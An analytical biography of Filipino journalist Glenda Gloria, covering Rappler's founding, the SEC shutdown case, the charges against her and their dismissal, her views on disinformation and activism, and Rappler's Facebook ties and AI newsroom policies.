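According to Rappler's own history, the idea for Rappler dates from late 2010. Ressa and Lilibeth "Beth" Frondoso, a former executive producer of ABS-CBN's newscast *TV Patrol*, had started thinking about how television would change once audiences could take part in it. Then, one night over drinks, Ressa and Gloria discussed how journalism would change, what citizens could contribute and whether this could strengthen democracy. They brought in Chay Hofileña, a journalist who taught at the Ateneo university, and several others, including Vitug and Bagayaua-Mendoza from Newsbreak.

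Rappler counts Ressa, Gloria, Hofileña and Frondoso as its four founders. Its staff call them the "Manangs", a respectful word for older sisters. Gloria's biography dates the founding to July 2011, and the group opened a Facebook page called Move.PH at about the same time. They released a test version of the website on 1 January 2012 and formally launched it on 12 January. The name combines "rap", meaning "talk", with "ripple".

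On the day the test site opened, the Inquirer published a Rappler report that the University of Santo Tomas had given the country's chief justice, Renato Corona, a doctorate without the required dissertation. Gloria had studied at the same university.

Rappler's core team was about a dozen journalists, artists and technology specialists from two generations. In a speech in November 2021, Gloria recalled that their vision was "to use social media for social change". They had reason to be optimistic, since activists were still praising social media's role in the Arab Spring and large numbers of Filipinos had joined Facebook. Rappler asked readers for information through Move.PH, its citizen journalism arm, and through a "mood meter" on each story, where they chose one of eight emotions. The plan also made Rappler dependent on Facebook from the start, before Gloria became one of the platform's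 critics.

Newsbreak merged with the new company and became its investigative arm. According to Rappler's account of its ownership, the magazine's founders, including Gloria, helped raise the initial funding, along with Ressa and two Philippine companies, Hatchd and Dolphin Fire. Newsbreak, which had one wealthy backer, had never had such a broad base of funding.

### Nine years as managing editor

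Gloria ran Rappler's newsroom from the site's founding until November 2020. Rappler describes her task as combining traditional journalism with new crowd-sourcing methods. The Asia Foundation's *The Heady Early Days of Rappler* (2022) reports that the site averaged 40 million page views a month ten years after its launch.

The job became much harder after Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016. Rappler reported critically on his war on drugs and on the fake accounts that promoted him online. The palace later barred Rappler's journalists from going near the president, and they lost access to important cabinet secretaries and agencies. Gloria, who set the daily agenda, had to direct coverage of the government without that access.

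Gloria spent part of this period at Harvard as one of 24 fellows in the Nieman Foundation's class of 2018. The fellowship brings working journalists to the university for an academic year, and she finished hers in May 2018. She was therefore probably at Harvard that January, when the SEC ordered Rappler to close.

The attacks also scared off advertisers. Gloria said in her 2021 speech that the company had to find other income as a result, such as business research, grants and memberships, and that it was entering its third year of positive net income. That would mean Rappler became profitable in about 2019, when she and Ressa were facing criminal charges. In a Rappler interview with Vitug in January 2022, she said, "We knew early on that we were facing tyranny," and added that if you yield an inch to a tyrant, he will want more.

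In November 2020 Ressa went on sabbatical to work on disinformation and the survival of independent journalism. She remained chief executive, and Gloria took over from her as executive editor.

### The foreign-ownership allegation

The Philippine constitution allows only Filipinos to own mass media. In 2015 Rappler's parent company, Rappler Holdings, raised money from two foreign investors, North Base Media and the American philanthropic fund Omidyar Network, by issuing Philippine Depositary Receipts (PDRs). A PDR gives its holder the right to the delivery or sale of an underlying share, but usually does not count as ownership of the company. Other media companies had used PDRs, and the SEC approved both of Rappler's deals, according to the Inquirer's *IN THE KNOW*.

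In July 2017 Duterte claimed in his annual address to Congress that Americans fully owned Rappler. On 11 January 2018 the SEC revoked the certificates of incorporation of Rappler and Rappler Holdings. It based its decision on a paragraph in the Omidyar receipts that required Rappler to get Omidyar's approval before changing its articles of incorporation or by-laws. The SEC treated this as foreign control and accused the company of using deception to get around the constitution.

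Rappler replied that it was entirely Filipino-owned and that the Supreme Court had already upheld Philippine Depositary Receipts (PDRs). In February 2018, Omidyar Network donated its PDRs, valued at $1.5 million, to Rappler's Filipino managers, so any control the receipts conferred was no longer foreign.

In her 2021 speech, Gloria called Rappler the only "journalist-owned and journalist-led" media company in the Philippines and said that no businessman could phone to have a story killed. Journalists certainly ran Rappler, but the claim that they owned it is weaker, at least for the years before the closure order. In 2017, Dolphin Fire held 31.2 percent of Rappler Holdings, Ressa held 23.8 percent, and Hatchd and the businessman Benjamin So held 17.9 percent each. The owners' profession did not bear on the legal question, which was whether they were Filipino.

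The SEC's objection had some substance. When the Court of Appeals first reviewed the order, in July 2018, it thought the disputed paragraph "would appear tantamount to some foreign control" and declined to reverse the SEC. But it also found that both sides to the deal seemed to have acted in good faith and that Omidyar had never used the power. Closing the company should have been a last resort. The court told the SEC to reconsider the penalty in light of Omidyar's donation.

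### The charges against Gloria

Gloria has counted at least 11 investigations and cases that Duterte's government and its allies brought against Rappler, Ressa, herself and other staff. Most did not name her. Prosecutors charged her under the Anti-Dummy Law and the Securities Regulation Code. She was also a respondent in two libel complaints, but neither led to charges against her.

Both charges came from the Omidyar deal. The Anti-Dummy Law forbids foreigners to intervene in the management or control of businesses reserved for Filipinos, and it also applies to Filipinos who let them. Prosecutors accused Gloria as a director of Rappler, along with Ressa and five others who had sat on the board in 2016. Unlike the suit the president's husband had brought against Newsbreak, the charges did not concern her work as an editor.

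The prosecutor in Pasig, the Metro Manila city where Rappler has its offices, signed the indictment on 20 March 2019. The accused got a copy only on 26 March, after asking for it. Gloria immediately said she would file a motion for reconsideration, but the prosecutor filed the charges in court that same afternoon.

Gloria posted bail of 90,000 pesos, about 1,700 dollars, on the anti-dummy charge. *Rappler chief arrested anew, posts bail* (Villegas 2019) reported on 29 March that she and the other directors were out on bail. Police arrested only Ressa, who had been abroad when the charges were filed. They met her at Manila's airport that morning. The businessmen on the board had posted bail two days earlier, before the court issued a warrant. According to CPJ's *Glenda Gloria*, the warrants of 28 March also covered other Rappler executives, but they seem to have had no practical effect on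 anyone who had already posted bail. Duterte's spokesman, Salvador Panelo, said that Ressa should defend herself in court and stop using press freedom "as an excuse to attack the administration". Gloria pleaded not guilty on 10 April.

The securities charge required a second bail, which a later court order gives as 126,000 pesos. Rappler's list of the cases gives 128,000, but its total of 216,000 for both charges fits better with the court's figure. Gloria asked for a reduction, citing her "financial ability as a journalist" and her regular participation in the proceedings. In October 2019 Judge Elma Rafallo-Lingan halved the amount to 63,000.

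In the same order, Lingan agreed that prosecutors had violated the directors' right to due process. The directors had argued that they never had a chance to answer the securities charge during the prosecutors' investigation, because they knew only of an investigation under the Anti-Dummy Law. Lingan also criticised the "undue haste" with which the case had reached the court. She sent the securities charge back for a proper investigation and suspended the anti-dummy trial in the meantime, Rappler reported.

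This took four years. The solicitor general, the government's lawyer, challenged the order in 2020 and later withdrew the challenge. In July 2023 the Court of Appeals told Lingan to go ahead with the reinvestigation. Prosecutors then dropped the charge, apparently in the last months of 2023. Ressa's lawyers announced the decision in Doughty Street Chambers' *Amal Clooney and Caoilfhionn Gallagher KC welcome dismissal*, writing that the prosecution had conceded it lacked the evidence to charge her. Their statement is mainly about Ressa, but all the directors faced the same charge, which carried a maximum of 21 years in prison, and prosecutors almost certainly dropped it for Gloria too.

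The anti-dummy charge, which carried a maximum sentence of 15 years, did go to trial. On 13 June 2025 Judge Marie Joyce Manongsong acquitted Gloria, Ressa and four other former or current directors. James Bitanga, whom prosecutors had charged with them in 2019, was not among the six. The judge granted their demurrers to evidence, which are motions to dismiss a case because the prosecution's evidence is too weak to convict, so the defence did not have to present its side.

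Manongsong's reasoning matters particularly for someone in Gloria's position, because she found that the SEC had assumed each of the accused took part in the deal because of the office he or she held. That was enough to penalise a company but not to convict a person. The prosecutors had simply adopted the SEC's findings. The Inquirer's *Pasig court junks antidummy case vs Rappler execs* reported that they produced no board resolution or company record showing what any of the accused had done to issue the receipts. Manongsong also found no proof that Omidyar had gained control of Rappler. GMA News' *Pasig RTC junks Anti-Dummy Law case vs. Maria Ressa, other Rappler execs* quotes her calling the evidence "grossly insufficient".

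Gloria did not have to stand trial for libel. In 2018 the National Bureau of Investigation included her and the other directors in a cyber libel complaint over a 2012 article about the businessman Wilfredo Keng. The justice department decided to charge only Ressa and the article's writer, Reynaldo Santos Jr. In November 2021 the energy secretary, Alfonso Cusi, filed libel complaints against seven media companies. He named Gloria, Ressa, Hofileña and the reporter Aika Rey in the complaint against Rappler. He withdrew the complaints on 24 June 2022.

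The cyber libel case therefore continued only against Ressa and Santos. A Manila court convicted them in June 2020, and their appeal was still pending at the end of 2025, according to PEN International's *Maria RESSA*. The five tax evasion charges were against Ressa and Rappler Holdings and ended in acquittals in 2023. Gloria represented Rappler Holdings as its vice president at an arraignment in one of those cases, in Pasig in October 2020, but she was not personally accused.

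### The end of the closure order

The SEC reconsidered its order, as the Court of Appeals had asked, and reached the same conclusion in February 2021. It rejected Rappler's appeal on 28 June 2022, two days before Duterte left office. Gloria had been executive editor for a year and a half by then. Rappler kept publishing and said in a statement quoted by Vera Files that it was "business as usual", because in its view the SEC could not enforce the order without a court's approval.

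Rappler went back to the Court of Appeals, which in July 2024 ruled in its favour and ordered the SEC to restore the certificates. The judges criticised the SEC far more harshly than the court had six years earlier, calling its conduct "the height of grave abuse of discretion". They wrote that Rappler had received preferential treatment, but "a negative one". They also ruled that a fault in the receipts, which the company had since fixed, could not justify the "obliteration of a mass media entity", as the Inquirer's *Rappler wins appeal vs SEC shutdown order* reported. On 11 July 2025 the court denied the SEC's request to reconsider, finding that Rappler and Omidyar had consistently shown good faith, according to the Daily Tribune's *Rappler wins in CA ruling; shutdown order blocked* (2025).

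The solicitor general asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal, then withdrew the request, giving up the appeal. On 20 January 2026 the court declared the case "closed and terminated", in a resolution that became public on 2 April. The justices did not rule on whether the receipts were lawful, although the Inquirer's *SC junks with finality SEC's plea to shut down Rappler* (2026) makes the resolution sound like a judgment against the SEC. The 2024 decision stands, and because the court ordered the immediate entry of judgment, no court can change it except to correct clerical errors.

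## Executive editor of Rappler since 2020

Gloria took over from Ressa as executive editor in November 2020, eighteen months before the election that returned the Marcos family to the presidency. Ressa stayed on as president and chief executive.

### The succession

Rappler announced that Gloria would set its overall editorial direction and policies and make sure the company achieved its mission. Hofileña, who had headed Newsbreak, became managing editor and took over Gloria's old work of setting the daily agenda and supervising editorial operations. Frondoso went from video production to a job linking the editorial and revenue teams. Among the younger managers, Bagayaua-Mendoza took charge of digital strategy, and Miriam Grace Go moved from news editor to head of Newsbreak and research. Paterno Esmaquel II replaced Go as news editor, with responsibility for deploying the reporters.

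The founders meant these promotions to prepare a younger generation to run the company. On 6 October 2023 they appointed Natashya Gutierrez as president. She had been one of Rappler's first dozen employees and had opened its Jakarta bureau before becoming editor-in-chief of Vice News in the Asia-Pacific region. Ressa gave up the title of president but remained chief executive. According to PressOne.PH's *Natashya Gutierrez, Pia Ranada, and Jon Dayao occupy major posts in Rappler*, Gutierrez was to shape how Rappler's journalism, technology and community work developed. Ranada, who had covered the presidential palace under Duterte, became head of community, and Dayao was chief technology officer.

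Gutierrez's formal duties overlapped with Gloria's. Two years later a colleague still credited Gloria with setting the vision for the same three areas and keeping the business sustainable. Gloria also chaired the board, according to a biography by Women in News, a programme of WAN-IFRA. The founders had brought a younger manager into the leadership but had not yet handed it over, with Ressa as chief executive and Gloria as executive editor and chair.

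### How she runs the newsroom

The most detailed account of Gloria as a boss is *Journalist of the Year* (2025), which collects tributes from her staff. Rappler published it as a newsletter on 30 November, and the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted it. Its unnamed author had worked under Gloria as a reporter at The Manila Times, where Gloria was news editor in the 1990s, and again at Newsbreak. The author writes as Rappler's managing editor, so Hofileña may well have left that post by then.

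Esmaquel, by then a reporter again, compares Gloria to a general who issues precise battle plans and then lets reporters find their own way. He says she forgives wrong decisions but not indecision, and fumes at reporters who need an editor's help with every step. She signs her emails "Courage on." Jodesz Gavilan, a researcher, recalls Gloria's constant advice to read widely, which reassured Gavilan that reading was part of the job. Another reporter, Jairo Bolledo, says that Gloria taught him to look beyond what people tell him and that she protects those who confide in her.

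None of the tributes mentions Gloria's failures, which is unsurprising because employees were praising their boss in a company newsletter after she had won an award. Esmaquel's is the most useful because he describes a habit that some reporters must find hard to live with.

Gloria's description of the newsroom suggests that the freedom has limits. In May 2024 she and Ressa spoke to Nieman journalism fellows at Harvard, and Nieman Reports published edited excerpts as *Are You Going to Contribute to the Chaos?* (2024). She said that Rappler does not assign junior reporters to complex subjects such as disinformation because they would take too long to learn them. Even experienced reporters, in her view, should try out their ideas on a good editor and their peers.

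She also said that Rappler now takes story ideas from people in the communities it covers, develops them, and discusses the published stories with its audience, who may point out something the reporter missed. She called this "a slow kind of journalism" and thought it could help rebuild a public sphere that fast technology had damaged.

### The keynote of November 2021

That damage was the subject of her best-known speech. Gloria gave it in November 2021 to the Asian Congress for Media and Communication, an online conference, a month after Ressa and the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov won the Nobel Peace Prize. She greeted the audience from what she called the "Nobel Newsroom". The journal Pacific Journalism Review published the speech in 2022, with additions about the election.

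Gloria said that Rappler first noticed the change in the months before the 2016 campaign. Campaign teams were building online groups that relied on algorithms to spread propaganda, and they gave "laptop warriors" daily targets for their hatred. Journalists then found that platforms gave fakes and memes the same prominence as their work.

She argued that the state under Duterte used three tactics against the press. It spread half-truths and lies about imagined enemies, which frightened ordinary citizens as well as journalists. It tried to destroy the reputations of independent voices online by repeatedly and falsely linking them to vested interests. It also exploited people's existing resentment of the media with the simple message that journalists were biased, corrupt and in the pay of oligarchs.

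Her main evidence for the last tactic was the word "presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute" that pro-Duterte influencers had circulated for years. In June 2018 Rappler's researchers reported that the word appeared in posts in at least 194 Facebook groups, which had 6.57 million members in total.

The total adds up group memberships, so it counts anyone who belonged to several groups more than once, and one member's post was enough to put a whole group on the list. Even if every membership had been a different person, the total would equal about 8 percent of the 83 million Filipinos who, by Gloria's figure, used Facebook each month. The count shows that the insult had spread widely among organised groups, but not that the government directed them, which is the harder part of her claim to prove.

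The message about oligarchs also worked partly because it had some truth to it. Rich families and businessmen do own much of the Philippine media, and Newsbreak had depended on one of them. Gloria's answer was Rappler's ownership by journalists, which was central to the first of her three reasons for hope, that every crisis is an opportunity.

Her second reason was the community. Rappler had found a core audience that, "while not massive", cared about holding leaders to account. Its staff held forums with schools, charities and businesses, briefed them on how disinformation spreads, and joined protest rallies for press freedom. Her third reason was that a crisis forces people to change their minds. Losing advertisers had made Rappler rethink its income, and it sold memberships with exclusive content and events without putting the site behind a paywall.

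All three reasons come from the experience of one company with an internationally famous chief executive. ABS-CBN, Gloria's former employer, fared much worse. Congress refused to renew its franchise in 2020, and community support could not replace a licence to broadcast. CPJ staff who visited in 2023 found that the broadcaster had closed its regional bureaus and laid off hundreds of reporters.

### "Journalism is activism"

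Gloria ended the keynote by telling journalists to join other groups in resisting authoritarianism. "In this environment, make no doubt: Journalism is activism," she said. She repeated the idea in Nieman Reports in June 2022, adding that "this has never been debated in our part of the world".

That is too strong. Rappler has not abandoned the norm of impartiality, under which reporters don't take sides in the disputes they cover, so that readers on every side can trust the facts. Its rules on artificial intelligence, for instance, make the staff responsible for the fairness and completeness of what they publish. A fundraising page, Rappler's *Power Journalism That Makes a Difference*, objects to people who "simplistically" equate critical questions with opposition to the government. An editor who calls journalism activism makes it easier for people to do this.

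Much depends on what the activism is for. Journalists can campaign for press freedom or a jailed colleague's release and still report fairly on a tax bill or an election, because they are defending the conditions they need to work at all. Resisting authoritarianism is a wider aim. When millions of voters support a leader whom an editor considers authoritarian, they see resistance as taking a side and have a reason to discount the reporting.

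Her remarks to the Nieman fellows are a better defence than the slogan. She rejected "he said, she said" reporting, which gives a true and a false statement equal weight. She accepted that reporters start a story with some knowledge of the subject, which she distinguished from judgement, but she also called reporting "a process of discovery". A reporter should ask whether an interview is meant to find something out or only to show that the other side had its turn.

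An activist who has already settled on the conclusion fails that test as a reporter, because nothing in the interview could change the story. Editors who apply the test may also leave out someone with a right to answer an accusation because they consider that person a poor source. Ressa went further than Gloria at the same event, saying of Rappler's reports on the online attacks against it, "I didn't show another side. Here's the data." Data can show how often a network of accounts posted a phrase, but finding out who paid for the posts and why usually requires interviews.

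Gloria's reporting was more careful than the slogan. She plainly wanted Jonas Burgos found, but her article on him reported both the officers' denials and his rebel ties.

### The press under Marcos Jr.

The *Nieman Reports* essay appeared a week before Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, took office on 30 June 2022. Gloria asked whether he would "give Filipino journalists hell" as Duterte had, and the early signs worried her. The day after Congress proclaimed him the winner, he gave an interview to only three reporters, two of them from partisan networks whose owners, both church leaders, had backed him. At an earlier press conference his spokesman had ignored a Rappler reporter's questions six times. Marcos chose as press secretary a vlogger who had often attacked journalists and wanted to accredit other bloggers and vloggers to the palace press corps.

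She traced this to a campaign that had not relied on the press. Marcos skipped the election commission's debates and spent years on YouTube promoting the lie that his father's rule had been a golden age. Human Rights Watch (2022) independently gave a similar account, reporting that Marcos relied on vloggers and influencers and benefited from massive disinformation on Facebook and TikTok, and that his supporters made Rappler their biggest target for online abuse.

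Gloria also claimed that propaganda and lying had never in recent memory been so effective in winning votes. This is harder to establish. Marcos won about 31 million votes, but money and patronage also decide Philippine elections, as she acknowledged, and their effects are hard to separate from those of propaganda and lying.

"Generally it's a better environment from hell," Gloria told CPJ for *In Marcos Jr.'s Philippines, milder tone belies harsh media reality* (2023). Rappler's editors said that online abuse had fallen sharply and that President Marcos did not attack the media as Duterte had. Gloria still felt "anxiety that this isn't going to last", especially if coverage of him became more critical.

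The National Union of Journalists of the Philippines was more pessimistic. It recorded 53 press freedom violations in Marcos's first year, ranging from libel cases to physical attacks, compared with an average of 41 a year under Duterte. Both accounts can be right, but the union's figures are a better guide to the country than Gloria's remark, which reflects the mood in one Manila newsroom. Duterte had singled out Rappler, so Marcos made an immediate difference there by leaving it alone, while reporters in the provinces still faced local politicians, the police and accusations of being communists.

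The union was still wary in 2026, after the Supreme Court closed the shutdown case. Its chairperson, Jonathan de Santos, told Bulatlat there was no assurance that Marcos or a later president would not use the same tactics (*SC decision on Rappler case*, 2026).

### Facebook as partner and subject

Rappler investigates Facebook and is also one of the outside organisations that Facebook's parent company, Meta, pays to check claims on its platforms. Gloria called this "a strange relationship that both helps—and shames—Facebook" in the keynote. She told the Nieman fellows that the company was a "frenemy" and that people ask why Rappler takes grants from Facebook as a fact-checker. Her answer was "Why not?", though she added that Rappler did not romanticise the relationship.

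This answer is thin, even allowing for the fact that the excerpts were edited. The worry is that a newsroom may go easier on a company that pays it, perhaps without noticing. The best reply is that Rappler did not go easy on Facebook. Gloria accused the company of being the main channel for attacks on journalists while her newsroom was its partner. She could also argue that false claims on Facebook reach more Filipinos than any news site does, so a fact-checker who refuses to work there will not reach most of the people who need the correction. She credited the pressure with "some key steps" by the company, but did not list them in the speech.

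Dependence turned out to be the more serious problem. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. According to the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*, it had "no immediate plan" to do so elsewhere, but many partners expected their current contracts to be the last. Asia Sentinel's *Meta's Breakup With US Fact-Checkers* reported that Rappler was one of four partners in the Philippines, with Vera Files, PressOne.PH and MindaNews.

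The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries and found that, on average, Meta's share of their income fell from 45.5 percent to 34.3 percent. About three-quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Rappler was probably safer than groups that only check facts because it also had income from memberships, research work and advertising. But Meta, which Rappler investigates, could still end part of Rappler's income with a single decision.

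### AI in the newsroom

Gloria described the same double role with AI. Rappler has an "AI cluster", a working group on the governance of AI and technology, the subject she wants Rappler to be known for. Its reporters also use AI tools. She said the newsroom had to agree on why it wanted these tools before choosing any, and her reason was to give journalists more time for meaningful work.

The resulting guidelines, which Rappler publishes on its site, require a small group of employees to test each tool and senior managers to approve it. Staff may use AI to summarise, transcribe, translate, sort data and check grammar, but not as a substitute for interviews, research and corroboration. AI tools may not replace employees or make decisions. Rappler must label AI-generated content, and a person must review and approve it before publication. Gloria said in May 2024 that Rappler had "just published"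 the rules, but a later Rappler article dates them to 2023. She may have meant a revision.

The rule on human review is the hardest to keep. In July 2023 Rappler added a button that condenses a story into three points, and it warns readers that the summaries may have errors. The warning satisfies the rule on labelling, but it would hardly be necessary if an editor had checked every summary. The review rule is even harder to keep with a chatbot, because nobody can approve each answer before a reader sees it.

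Rappler deals with this by having its chatbot, Rai, answer readers' questions only from Rappler's own reporting. Rai began as a moderator for focus groups, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). In discussions on Rappler's app, AI flags possible rule violations and human moderators decide what to do, as a Rappler staff member explained in DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*.

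The newest project is a reader assistant that will explain unfamiliar names and events within a story. Hapal writes in *Why readers leave (and what we're building about it)* that only about 15 percent of visits to Rappler go beyond one page, although the archive has over 400,000 articles. In a survey before the work began, about two-thirds of readers said they often or almost always needed more background on complex stories.

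It is unclear how much of this is Gloria's work. Ressa told the Nieman fellows that she builds the technology with the technical team while Gloria runs the newsroom, so Gloria probably worked on the editorial policy rather than the products. *Rappler among 12 global publishers awarded AI innovation grant* (2026), another article that MEXC reposted, reports that OpenAI supported Rai's early work and that Google's news programme supports the reader assistant. Rappler wants to be an authority on AI governance but has taken money from two of the companies it has to cover. As with Facebook, "Why not?" is not an adequate reason for doing so, and the editorial policy has to address the funding.

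### Recognition as an editor

In June 2023, at a congress in Taiwan, WAN-IFRA gave Gloria its Women in News Editorial Leadership Award for Southeast Asia. Emang Mutapati of The Voice in Botswana and Lina Ejeilat of 7iber in Jordan won for Africa and the Arab region. The award honours an editor's whole career and her newsroom's contribution to society. WAN-IFRA had extended it to Southeast Asia only in 2021, and the 2022 winner was Ging Reyes, who had succeeded Ressa as head of news at ABS-CBN, according to CMFR's *Rappler's Gloria is WAN-IFRA's 2023 journalism laureate* (2023).

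The programme's biography of Gloria also dates her first job, at the Inquirer, to January 1986, a month before Marcos fled. This is more exact than the 1985 date and probably right.

Her acceptance speech was more sober than the keynote. She said courage was "often all you need as a first step" but also needed support from outside journalism and enough competence to show that good journalism could pay. She believed Rappler had survived Duterte and Facebook partly because journalists had made the "life-and-death decisions" (Rappler, 2023). She acknowledged that most newsrooms in poorer countries were less fortunate, and their editors constantly had to choose between the journalism and keeping the business running.

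Esquire Philippines named her Journalist of the Year in 2025 at the annual Man at His Best event. The Flame reported that the magazine honoured her for her decades of work and her leadership in building investigative and digital newsrooms. Rappler's newsletter ended with a joke about the event's name: "The best man for the job… is a woman." She appears to have remained executive editor in 2026 and to have made no public statement that year as major as the keynote.
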